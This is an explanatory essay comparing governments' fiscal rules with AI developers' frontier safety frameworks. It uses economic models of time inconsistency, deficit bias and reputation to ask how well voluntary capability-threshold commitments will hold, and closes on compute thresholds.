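# What fiscal rules teach about frontier AI safety commitments and capability thresholds

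## What fiscal rules and frontier safety frameworks are

A fiscal rule is a long-lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks and handle any it finds. In both cases an institution makes a promise about its own later conduct, usually before the promise constrains it much, and is then mostly responsible for keeping it. Governments have used fiscal rules for decades, and economists have tracked the results in more than a hundred countries, so there is enough evidence to show where such limits hold and where they fail. AI developers published their first frameworks in 2023, and most frameworks are still too new to provide much evidence of this kind.

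### Fiscal rules

The best-known fiscal rules are those of the European Union. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, member states agreed to keep the government deficit within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) and government debt within 60%. The deficit is what a government borrows in a year to cover spending beyond its revenue, and the debt is everything it still owes. A member state with a GDP of €500 billion may therefore borrow up to €15 billion a year and owe up to €300 billion in total.

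Many budget targets are not rules in this sense. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the International Monetary Fund (IMF) database of fiscal rules. To be included, a target must bind for at least three years, be open to revision only rarely (for instance, once in an electoral cycle), and cover a large share of the public finances, at a minimum those of the central government. Spending ceilings that ministers can change every year do not qualify. Nor do "pay-as-you-go" rules, which require any measure that widens the deficit to come with an offsetting saving, because they set no numerical limit on the budget as a whole. The latest edition dropped Nigeria because its government kept revising its targets from year to year. The database covers what the rules require on paper, not whether governments obey them.

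Fiscal rules come in four types. A debt rule, such as the EU's limit of 60% of GDP, caps the total a government owes. It addresses the long-run problem directly and is easy for the public to understand. But debt depends on exchange rates and interest rates as well as policy, and a ceiling gives a finance minister little guidance on this year's budget.

A budget balance rule, such as the EU's 3% limit, caps the yearly deficit, which governments control more closely than total debt. Some countries apply the cap to a "structural" balance, an estimate of the balance if the economy were running at its normal level. That spares them from cutting spending in a recession, but outsiders struggle to check the estimate. Alonso and colleagues warn that such estimates tend to treat good luck as permanent and bad luck as temporary.

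An expenditure rule limits how much a government spends, or how fast its spending grows. Ministries find it easy to operate, and it does not force cuts when a downturn shrinks tax receipts. But it does not cover revenue, so a government could keep to its spending limit, cut taxes and still add to its debt. Since 2025 EU members have had to keep to such spending ceilings, set for several years at a time, alongside the two older limits. Revenue rules are less common, partly because receipts rise and fall with the economy and are hard to control. They can set a floor to get governments to collect more tax, as in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, or a ceiling to limit the tax burden, as in Belgium.

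By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, more than twice as many as at the start of the century. Debt rules and budget balance rules are the most common, and most countries combine several types, with an average of 2.8 rules each. In 55 of these economies, at least one rule is supranational, meaning it comes from a group of states such as the EU. Some rules in countries such as Australia and Cambodia have no legal basis and rest on a political commitment or a coalition agreement, which makes them the fiscal rules most similar to an AI company's voluntary policy.

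Countries have adopted fiscal rules for different reasons. Colombia and Brazil wanted to commit to repairing their budgets after a crisis, while Chile and Mongolia wanted to keep volatile income from natural resources from driving public spending up and down. According to *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), the rules share the aim of reducing deficit bias, the tendency of governments to borrow more than is good for the public finances. A government can also use a rule to signal to lenders that it intends to manage its money soundly, though on average only about 60% of countries comply with their rules.

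### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that developers use capability as a proxy for risk. They presume that a model with certain capabilities would pose an unacceptable danger without protective measures, and they promise either to put those measures in place or to hold back further development and release.

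The threshold for biological weapons gives the clearest example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. By a basic background the company means something like an undergraduate science degree. Once a model has that ability, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises a package of protections at least as strong as the one it already runs:

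- classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous material, with exemptions for users the company trusts;
- continual attempts to break the safeguards, by specialist testers and by outsiders who earn a bounty for each way round that they find;
- security controls, including controls against the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.

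This threshold has already changed what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. A finance ministry, by contrast, may argue about how to count a deficit, but it does not usually tighten the budget merely because it cannot rule out that the deficit is over 3%.

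METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, by its own account in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024.

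Governments then took an interest, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, to define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to publish frameworks for doing so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Pistillo also notes that 17 Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues list twelve companies with a framework as of November 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Some of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI, had still not published one when METR compiled its index of frontier AI safety policies.

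The frameworks differ in scope and detail, but most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in harmful ways. Three of the frameworks matter most for the comparison with fiscal rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached its ninth version in July 2026, matches capability thresholds to the safeguards the company plans for itself. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has also matched them to stricter safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. The policy also commits Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers its models pose and explains its reasons for going ahead.

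OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes to it. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards.

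Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also part of what Pistillo calls the first wave of these policies. Like the other two, it ties its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, to stronger security and limits on deployment.

### The parts side by side

For a fiscal rule to work, someone has to measure the deficit, and something has to happen when it exceeds the limit. Alonso and colleagues define the main supporting parts. An escape clause lets a government depart from the rule temporarily in stated circumstances, such as war, a natural disaster or a severe downturn. A correction mechanism sets in advance the steps that must follow when the government breaches the rule or risks doing so. A fiscal council is a permanent, non-partisan public body that assesses the government's budget plans and performance. There were 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, so fewer than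 half of the countries with a rule had one.

Frameworks have parts that do roughly the same jobs, under other names. Their measurements are tests of the model, and the quality of a test depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most the model can do. A tester who makes little effort may miss a capability, whereas a ministry cannot hide a deficit by not looking hard for it. Some frameworks also let a developer weigh marginal risk, the risk its model adds given what other developers' models already make possible. This is the closest equivalent to an escape clause, because it can justify going ahead when the overall danger is high.

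The matches in the table are inferences from the two sets of documents. Neither the IMF's economists nor the developers draw them.

| Part | In a fiscal rule | In a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A number, such as a deficit of 3% of GDP or a debt of 60% | A capability threshold, usually a description in words, such as significant help with a biological weapon |
| Measurement | Government accounts and GDP statistics | Tests of the model, mostly by the developer itself, with varying effort at elicitation |
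| Escape clause | Temporary relief in a war, disaster or severe downturn | No standard form; the nearest is an argument from marginal risk, which Anthropic allows only with approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument plays a major role |
| Correction | Steps back to the limit, and in some countries compensation for past overshoots | Stronger safeguards, narrower access, or a delay or pause |
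| Monitor | A fiscal council; in the EU, also the European Commission | Company officers and boards, with outside evaluators who depend on the developer for access |
| Penalty | Higher borrowing costs and political embarrassment; in the euro area, possible fines | Mainly damage to reputation |

The last row reflects how little outside enforcement most frameworks have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legally required. A company can rewrite its framework by a decision of its own board, whereas EU deficit limits are set in a treaty between states.

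### Breaching a limit and reaching a threshold

The match in the first row is less exact than it looks. A government that runs a deficit of 4% of GDP under a 3% limit has broken the rule, unless an escape clause applies. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold must then apply the safeguards that its framework attaches to that threshold, and it breaks the commitment only if it goes ahead without them.

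A government breaches a deficit limit when its deficit exceeds the limit, so one measurement is enough to establish a breach. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have safeguards of the strength the framework requires. The developer is in breach only if the model has reached the threshold and the safeguards are weaker than required. An outsider checking compliance therefore has to measure both the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards, and neither has an agreed unit.

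OpenAI went through this sequence in public in August 2026. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that tests of Astra, a then-unreleased model, could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate security incident. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

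On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach that level and said that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The Preparedness Framework permitted the release provided the safeguards were sufficient, whereas a government that announced it had passed a 3% deficit limit and meant to stay there would appear to be breaking the rule. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on whether its safeguards were sufficient, not on whether Astra crossed the threshold.

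It follows that nobody can judge AI developers by counting threshold crossings, the way economists judge governments by counting the years in which the deficit exceeded the limit. A government that exceeds the limit is supposed to come back under it, whereas AI developers are trying to make their models more capable and do not expect the next one to fall back below the threshold. They promise instead that safeguards will keep up with capabilities.

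Some fiscal arrangements work more like this. Alonso and colleagues find that several countries, including Poland, Brazil and the Slovak Republic, have correction mechanisms that require the government to take certain steps while a breach is still only a risk. The EU's debt limit is a partial case, since a country with debt above 60% of GDP still satisfies the treaty if the debt is falling towards 60% at a satisfactory pace. Provisions like these resemble a capability threshold more closely than the 3% deficit limit does.

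## Why self-imposed limits are hard to keep, and how far the two cases match

A government can adopt a deficit limit in good faith and still break it a few years later. Economists give two explanations. One is time inconsistency, which means that even a well-meaning government may find that the limit it thought best when adopting it no longer seems best when it has to comply. The other is deficit bias, a tendency to borrow too much because borrowing is politically rewarding. Economists developed both ideas to study governments and central banks, so applying them to AI developers is inference.

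### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when someone makes it but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Suppose everyone would be better off if nobody built houses there, because protecting them would cost too much. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is worth the money. People can foresee this, so they build the houses and the government pays for the levees.

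The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, reduces the argument to two periods. In the first, people decide how much to save or invest based on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, the government can no longer influence those decisions, so it chooses a different policy from the one it announced, even though its goals have not changed and it has learned nothing new. Because people foresee this, they don't believe the announcement, and everyone ends up worse off than if the government had been able to bind itself.

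A developer that promises restraint before it has a valuable model faces a similar sequence. At first it gives up little by promising, and the promise may attract staff who care about safety, reassure customers and persuade legislators that they need not act yet. By the time the model is ready, the developer has already collected most of these benefits, and it would immediately lose a lot by holding back. The theory predicts that the developer will go ahead, and that a legislator who understands its position will not rely on the promise. Investors are a little like the settlers on the flood plain. If they pay for data centres expecting the company to release whatever it trains, their spending makes a long delay harder to afford.

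Such incentives do not determine every decision. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 despite them, though a year-long pause would have been a much harder test.

### Deficit bias

Real governments are often short-sighted, unlike the one in Kydland and Prescott's model. *Rising Government Debt* (Yared, 2019) describes them as present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever period they are in. In the standard formula, a government gives the current year a weight of 1, the next year βδ, the year after that βδ², and so on. Here δ is the ordinary discount for each year of delay, and β, a number below 1, is an additional discount on all future years.

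If β is 0.7 and we ignore ordinary discounting, the government in 2026 gives 2027 and 2028 the same weight, 0.7 each, so it is willing to plan spending cuts in 2027 for the sake of 2028. When 2027 arrives, that year has a weight of 1 and 2028 still has only 0.7, so the government puts off the cuts. Yared compares such a government to a person who always wants to start exercising tomorrow. The government can foresee this, which is why it might want a fiscal rule.

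One source of the bias is the common-pool problem, in which each of several parties can spend money that all of them must repay. With N equal parties, each bears only 1/N of the cost of its own projects. Suppose one of ten parties proposes a €100 million project worth €30 million to its voters. Those voters will pay only €10 million, so the party supports the project even though the country loses €70 million. If all ten parties do the same, each group of voters gains €30 million and pays €100 million. Yared cites studies that find larger deficits in countries with more ministers and with more ideologically divided governments.

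Fear of losing office is another source. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that alternate in power and disagree about what to spend money on. A government that expects to lose the next election borrows to pay for its own priorities, and the next government has to repay the debt with money it would have spent on other things. In the model, debt is higher when the parties disagree more and when the government is more likely to lose.

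An AI developer has its own common-pool problem, because it collects most of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm, possibly far less than a tenth, if someone uses the model to make a weapon. Its equivalent of losing office is losing its lead. A company that expects a rival to overtake it, or expects to run out of money, has less reason to protect a reputation it may never get to use. If that is right, the more secure a company's position, the better it should keep its promises.

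Present bias also implies that developers will readily accept strict thresholds for capabilities that seem years away, then want to loosen those thresholds as their models get close to them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped its promise to apply the strictest safeguards on its own, fits this pattern, but it would also fit an honest change of mind about what one company can achieve.

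### When a promise holds

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked when a policymaker would keep to a rule that no court enforces. They compared the "temptation", which is the gain from cheating now, with the "enforcement", which is the present value of the loss that follows. The rule survives if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. In their model everyone sees a breach. If outsiders may miss it, the loss has to be scaled down by the chance that they do not:

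gain from breaking the promise < chance of detection × loss if detected

In a made-up example, a developer has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, which will take three months. Releasing it now would bring in an extra $220 million. Outsiders have an 80% chance of learning what the company did, but because the threshold is vague, there is only a 50% chance that they then agree it was a breach. The company therefore has a 40% chance of being found in breach, which would lose it $400 million through departing customers and staff and new legal trouble. Its expected loss is $160 million, less than the gain, so it breaks the promise.

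| What changes | Outsiders learn the facts | They agree it was a breach | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Gain from breaking | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | $400m | $160m | $220m | No |
| A perfect monitor | 100% | 50% | $400m | $200m | $220m | No |
| A clearer limit | 80% | 75% | $400m | $240m | $220m | Yes |
| A heavier penalty | 80% | 50% | $600m | $240m | $220m | Yes |
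| Safeguards ready in one month | 80% | 50% | $400m | $160m | about $73m | Yes |

The perfect monitor would have been enough with other numbers. But because the terms multiply, a weakness in one limits the effect of the others. Even a monitor who sees everything achieves little if the company can plausibly argue that its model never reached the threshold. Penalties are also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it has. In the last row, a developer that prepares its safeguards early has less to gain from breaking its commitment.

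Outsiders can also punish a company that has done nothing wrong. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, compares two promises a central bank can make to keep inflation down. If it promises a fixed exchange rate, the public can see at once whether it has kept its word, so the threat of lost trust is enough and never has to be carried out. If it promises slow growth of the money supply, which the public cannot observe directly in her model, people have to judge the bank by inflation. Inflation sometimes jumps for reasons outside the bank's control, and the bank then loses the public's trust even though it kept its promise. Stokey finds that promising a fixed exchange rate can work better because the public can observe it, even when the exchange rate is less closely tied to inflation than money growth is.

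False alarms weaken the incentive to keep a promise. If the developer in the example also has a 10% chance of being punished when it keeps its promise, breaking it adds only 30 percentage points to the risk of punishment, and the extra expected loss from breaking it falls from $160 million to $120 million.

Stricter promises are also harder to keep. In Barro and Gordon's example the ideal rule is zero inflation, but a central bank can always gain by surprising people with more. The public then expects high inflation for one period, and the bank loses exactly as much as it gained. Because the loss comes later, the bank discounts it and breaks the rule. It can keep a looser one. If the bank would choose 10% inflation when left to itself, and values next period at 90% of this one, their equations imply that the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.5%. If it values next period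 at only half of this one, the lowest is about 3.3%. An impatient developer might likewise keep a modest commitment and break a strict one, in which case the stricter framework would protect the public less.

### Restraint under competition

So far the gain from breaking a promise has not depended on what anyone else does, but governments that share a currency affect one another. In the model in *An Analysis of the Stability and Growth Pact* (Beetsma and Uhlig, 1999), a short-sighted government in a currency union does not fully account for how its debt affects the inflation rate all members share. Governments in this model have no reason to sign a debt pact while each has its own currency, but they do once they share one.

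Chari and Kehoe (2004), in *On the Desirability of Fiscal Constraints in a Monetary Union*, argue that governments have this reason to free-ride only if the central bank cannot commit to a policy in advance. If it can, limits on debt only do harm. Something similar may be true of AI developers. If they expect governments to cover most of the damage from an accident, each has a reason to take more risk. A law that reliably made them pay for the damage would reduce the need for a joint agreement.

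One country's restraint can encourage borrowing elsewhere. Halac and Yared (2015) point out in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* that between 2003 and 2008 Germany's deficit fell from 4.2% of GDP to 0.2%, while Greece's rose from 7.8% to 10.2%. Tight budgets in northern Europe helped lower interest rates across the region, and cheap credit led other countries to borrow more. In their model, countries with only a slight bias towards spending should jointly choose tighter limits than each would choose alone. If the bias is strong, they should jointly choose looser limits, because the resulting higher interest rates discourage everyone from borrowing.

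An AI developer that pauses may have a similar effect, since it leaves more chips and engineers for its rivals. The remedy applies less well to AI, because few people would want a careful developer to train more dangerous models to make chips more expensive.

A developer may be unable to hold back alone because a rival's release can raise its own gain from releasing. In the example, the expected loss is $160 million and the gain is $220 million. Suppose $120 million of that gain comes from customers the developer would otherwise lose to a rival that releases first. If the rival waits, the developer would gain only $100 million and keeps its promise, but if the rival releases, it would gain the full $220 million and breaks it. Two such companies may both wait or both release, and either outcome is stable. Although neither will hold back alone, an agreement to wait can last if each trusts the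 other to keep it. A clause that frees a developer from its promise when a competitor goes ahead does not undermine such an agreement.

Suppose instead that the companies are racing to be first, and the extra $120 million comes from winning customers away from a rival that is still waiting. A company then gains $220 million by releasing if its rival waits and $100 million if its rival has already released. Each company wants to break its promise exactly when the other keeps it. It is stable for one to release and the other to hold back, but this does little for public safety if the released model is the dangerous one. An agreement to wait would collapse unless monitors or penalties raised the expected loss from releasing above $220 million.

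In both kinds of race, a developer will hold back alone only if it expects to lose more than it would gain by following a rival that has already released. Countries meet this kind of condition more easily, because a government that borrows less has less to repay whatever its neighbours do. Germany even wrote a tighter limit on its structural deficit into its constitution than the EU requires. A developer that holds back avoids contributing to the harm, but it cannot prevent it if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. Cases where single countries have restrained themselves successfully are therefore too optimistic a guide to what one AI company can do.

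### How the two cases differ

Governments can measure debt in money, but testers can only estimate what a model can do. In the promise-keeping condition, this lowers the chance of detecting a breach and raises the chance of a false alarm. This difference makes fiscal evidence an overly optimistic guide to how well AI commitments will hold, though less so if the evidence comes from rules on the structural balance, which is also an estimate.

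Reputation helps enforce a rule when the same decision comes up repeatedly, as budgets do every year. In Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank keeps to its rule because it will need the public's trust in the next period. Developers release models more often than governments pass budgets, so the fiscal record may be too pessimistic a guide to routine commitments, such as publishing a risk assessment on time. It is much too optimistic a guide to a release that could lead to a catastrophe, because the developer would lose its reputation only after the damage was done, and a company that expected the release to decide the whole race might not care what people thought of it afterwards. Average compliance also matters less for such a release. A country can usually make up for a bad year by borrowing less in the next, but the compliance rate of about 60% that Acalin and colleagues report for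 fiscal rules would be alarming for a promise that a developer must not break even once.

Governments answer to voters and to the investors who buy their bonds. Voters are an unreliable check, since many of them like low taxes and high spending, but bondholders lose money if a government cannot repay, so they have a reason to demand higher interest from a reckless one. A developer's shareholders, by contrast, profit from an early release, and most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. Customers and employees may care more about safety, and a chief executive with no election to face can be patient. Even so, AI commitments are probably harder to keep than the fiscal evidence suggests, because no outside group has as direct a financial interest in a developer's restraint as bondholders have in a government's.

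AI also changes faster than institutions usually review their rules. The IMF's database includes only fiscal rules that bind for at least three years, whereas Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version less than three years after the first. Some of that revision is sensible. Yared explains that a limit should be looser when circumstances that only the government can observe are more volatile, because flexibility is then worth more. But Stokey argues that rules which are hard to change protect the public from incompetent or short-sighted officials, and a company that rewrites its policy every few months gives up much of that protection. Fiscal rules have had more time to become established, so evidence from them again overstates how well AI commitments will hold.

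The comparison may be too gloomy about law, because a state can bind a company from outside, while a sovereign government can usually repeal or ignore the rules it sets itself. The closest fiscal parallel to a company bound by law is a local authority under national rules. In 1999 Italy's central government imposed fiscal rules on its municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed them for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. *The economic consequences of fiscal rules* (Potrafke, 2023) describes how Grembi and colleagues compared towns just below that size with towns just above it, before and after the change. Over four years, deficits rose by around 30% where the government had relaxed the rules.

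This is also better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of national rules provide, because the Italian towns did not choose their rules. Countries whose voters favour small government are more likely to adopt a fiscal rule, and they might have borrowed less anyway, just as a cautious developer might behave well without a framework. Potrafke cautions that results from small municipalities may not apply elsewhere. AI companies also differ from Italian towns in that they can move their work to a country with weaker rules or lose customers to a developer there.

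## Choosing the limit: a number, a description or an argument

A limit can be a number, like the EU's 3% deficit limit, or a description, like most capability thresholds. A third option is to ask for an argument. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that those models will not lead to a catastrophe. All three forms have fiscal equivalents, and economists have long disagreed about which works best.

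### Simplicity, flexibility and enforceability

A fiscal rule should be simple enough for politicians, investors and voters to understand, flexible enough to let a government borrow in a recession, and enforceable, so that a government can't break it without consequences. IMF staff weighed these three aims against one another in 2018, in their work on the "second-generation" rules that many countries adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. The economists Xavier Debrun and Lars Jonung argued in 2019 that no rule can fully achieve all three.

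*From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (2026), from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, illustrates the problem with the example of a promise to balance the budget. If the government names a fixed date, everyone can check whether it succeeded, but a recession just before that date would force it to cut spending at the worst time. An escape clause for recessions would solve that but make the rule more complicated. A target that is always three years ahead is fairly simple and flexible, but the government can keep promising to tighten its budget later.

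The EU has tried to improve its fiscal limits by making them more detailed. Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer (2020), in *Redesigning EU fiscal rules*, recount that the 3% deficit limit and 60% debt limit began as plain numbers because their designers thought simplicity would make them credible. Governments soon broke them. The limits were too strict in recessions and too lax in the boom of the 2000s, so reforms in 2005, 2011, 2013 and 2015 added exceptions and further conditions. By 2020 each country had a target for its structural balance, set at the strictest of three separately calculated limits. Each country also had a cap on spending growth that excluded interest payments and some unemployment benefits and made allowances for investment and new taxes, but enforcement was still weak.

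AI frameworks involve the same conflict. A developer that tied its safeguards to a single test score would have a simple, enforceable limit, but the limit would be useless once models became too capable for the test to measure. If the developer added separate provisions for every kind of model and user, outsiders would struggle to understand them. A bare promise to keep risks acceptable would be simple and flexible, but nobody could enforce it.

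### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and drivers know in advance exactly what it means. "Do not drive at excessive speed" is a standard, because the driver, or a court in a dispute, has to decide what was excessive in the circumstances. Blanchard and colleagues use this example in arguing that the EU should replace its fiscal rules with standards. The EU treaty already contains a standard, "avoid excessive government deficits", but relies on numbers to apply it.

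Their main objection to rules is that economists could not write a good one, however complicated they made it, because nobody can list in advance every event that should change the limit or say how likely each one is. A rule strict enough to keep debt safe in all circumstances would be too strict most of the time, while one loose enough to let governments fight recessions would let some countries build up unsafe levels of debt.

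Under their proposal, governments would have to keep their debt "sustainable with high probability". Analysts would simulate many possible futures for the economy and calculate what primary balance (revenue minus all spending except interest) the country would need to stop its debt growing faster than GDP. The country would meet the standard if there were only a small chance, say 5% or less, that it needed a better balance than it had. Otherwise it would have to reduce its deficit, at a speed that depended on the size of the risk and the state of the economy. The standard still includes a numerical limit, but the limit applies to a forecast rather than to the government's accounts.

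The forecast partly depends on politics. The IMF's *Deciding When Debt Becomes Unsafe* (2022) sets out a two-step test. Analysts first estimate the chance that debt will keep rising. If that chance is not small enough, they ask whether the government would change its policies in time. The answer depends on whether the government is a coalition, who is likely to win the next elections and whether the country has defaulted before, so two countries with identical accounts could get different results.

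A standard also needs tougher enforcement than a rule. When European officials proposed the numerical limits in 1991, they offset the hard numbers with a soft procedure that left room for political judgement. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a standard open to interpretation may not meaningfully constrain anyone if the procedure is also soft. They would prefer an independent body, such as the European Court of Justice, to settle disputes. In extreme cases, this process could stop a national budget from becoming law.

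Since 1994, New Zealand's law has called for governments to keep debt at "prudent" levels. It relies on them to explain each year how their plans meet that aim, rather than on a court to enforce it. Blanchard and colleagues think this has worked well but would not be enough for the EU. If New Zealand's government borrows too much, its own voters bear most of the cost. In the euro area, part of the cost of a debt crisis falls on other countries, whose citizens have no vote in the country that caused it.

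Acalin and colleagues are more sceptical and would limit standards to countries with strong budget institutions and independent oversight, "conditions that are not easily met". For most emerging and developing economies, and some rich ones, they recommend a debt limit and a path for spending or the deficit that is consistent with it. The IFS would like Britain to replace its pass-or-fail rules with stated principles and eight to ten indicators, each rated red, amber or green. But it would wait until the government had regained the confidence of bond investors, and it accepts that the new system might restrain borrowing less. In effect, a government would have to show that it could manage its budget under a rule before it could use a standard.

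The EU's 2024 reform was a compromise that added multi-year spending ceilings to the older limits of 3% and 60%. For a country above either limit, the European Commission proposes a spending path based on an analysis of the country's debt. The path covers four years, or up to seven if the government promises suitable reforms and investment. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, had criticised an earlier version of the plan for giving the Commission an outsized role, because it would both propose the path and assess the country's counter-offer. The final law uses more numbers to limit the Commission's discretion. For example, a country with debt above 90% of GDP must plan to reduce it by an average of at least one percentage point of GDP a year.

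### Setting a debt limit with a safety margin

Economists can work out a debt limit in two steps. They estimate the highest debt a country could sustain, then subtract a margin for bad luck. The highest sustainable debt depends on the largest primary surplus the government could keep up for many years. Blanchard and colleagues give the formula:

highest sustainable debt = largest primary surplus × (1 + g) / (r − g)

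Here r is the interest rate on the debt, g is the economy's growth rate, and the debt and the surplus are both shares of GDP. For example, if a government can sustain a primary surplus of 3% of GDP, the interest rate is 5% and growth is 2%, then its highest sustainable debt is 3% × 1.02 / 0.03, or 102% of GDP.

Suppose GDP was €500 billion last year and the government ended the year owing €510 billion. This year GDP grows to €510 billion, and the interest on the debt is €25.5 billion. The debt can grow by 2%, or €10.2 billion, without rising as a share of GDP. The government has to pay the other €15.3 billion of interest, exactly 3% of this year's GDP, from its primary surplus. If it owed any more, even its largest possible surplus would not stop the debt from growing faster than the economy.

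The formula sets no ceiling when growth is higher than the interest rate, as it was in much of Europe in 2020. But heavy borrowing can push up interest rates. In one of their examples, Blanchard and colleagues assume that each extra percentage point of debt raises the rate by 0.02 points, which gives a limit of 242% of GDP. If the effect is twice as strong, the limit is 178%. They think the safe level is much lower than these figures, because lenders who fear that a country might reach its limit will demand more interest, which lowers the limit.

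To set the margin, *How to calibrate fiscal rules* (Eyraud, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses past data on growth, interest rates and exchange rates to simulate many paths for debt over about six years. It then finds a starting level from which no more than 10% of the paths go above the highest sustainable debt. If 90% of the paths in the made-up country raise debt by no more than 22 percentage points, the government should set its ceiling at 102 minus 22, or 80% of GDP.

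| What changes | Highest sustainable debt | Margin for shocks | Debt ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102% | 22 points | 80% |
| The interest rate is 6%, not 5% | 76.5% | 22 points | 54.5% |
| The largest lasting surplus is 2%, not 3% | 68% | 22 points | 46% |
| The government accepts a 5% risk, not 10% | 102% | 30 points | 72% |

The first three rows of the table use the same margin for simplicity, though a rise in interest rates does more damage when debt is higher. The margin also has to be larger if the economy is volatile or the government reacts slowly to rising debt.

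In this example, an error of one percentage point in the interest rate or the surplus matters more than doubling the government's caution. The surplus is particularly hard to estimate. After adjusting for the economic cycle, Italy went from a primary deficit of 2.7% of GDP in 1989 to a surplus of 8.8% in 1997, but the surplus was gone by 2006. Eyraud and colleagues also caution that their simulations assume good and bad shocks are equally likely, although bad ones may be larger or more common. Many governments skip the calculation and copy a neighbour or join a union with a common limit, which helps explain why debt ceilings cluster between 60% and 70%.

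A government also has to avoid spending the margin. According to the IFS, British governments tend to treat the limit on borrowing as a target and spend whatever room a better forecast gives them. In March 2025 the government was on course to meet its tightest rule with 0.3% of GDP to spare. Judging by forecasts since 2010, a margin of that size would disappear by the next forecast 34% of the time. The government doubled the margin that November, which reduces the chance to 19%. An AI developer under commercial pressure may likewise treat a threshold set below the point of danger as a target.

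### Counting compute or describing capabilities

The closest AI equivalent to a debt ceiling is a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses a threshold ten times higher.

A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European figure and below the Californian one. An inspector with access to the training records could check this without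 testing what the model can do.

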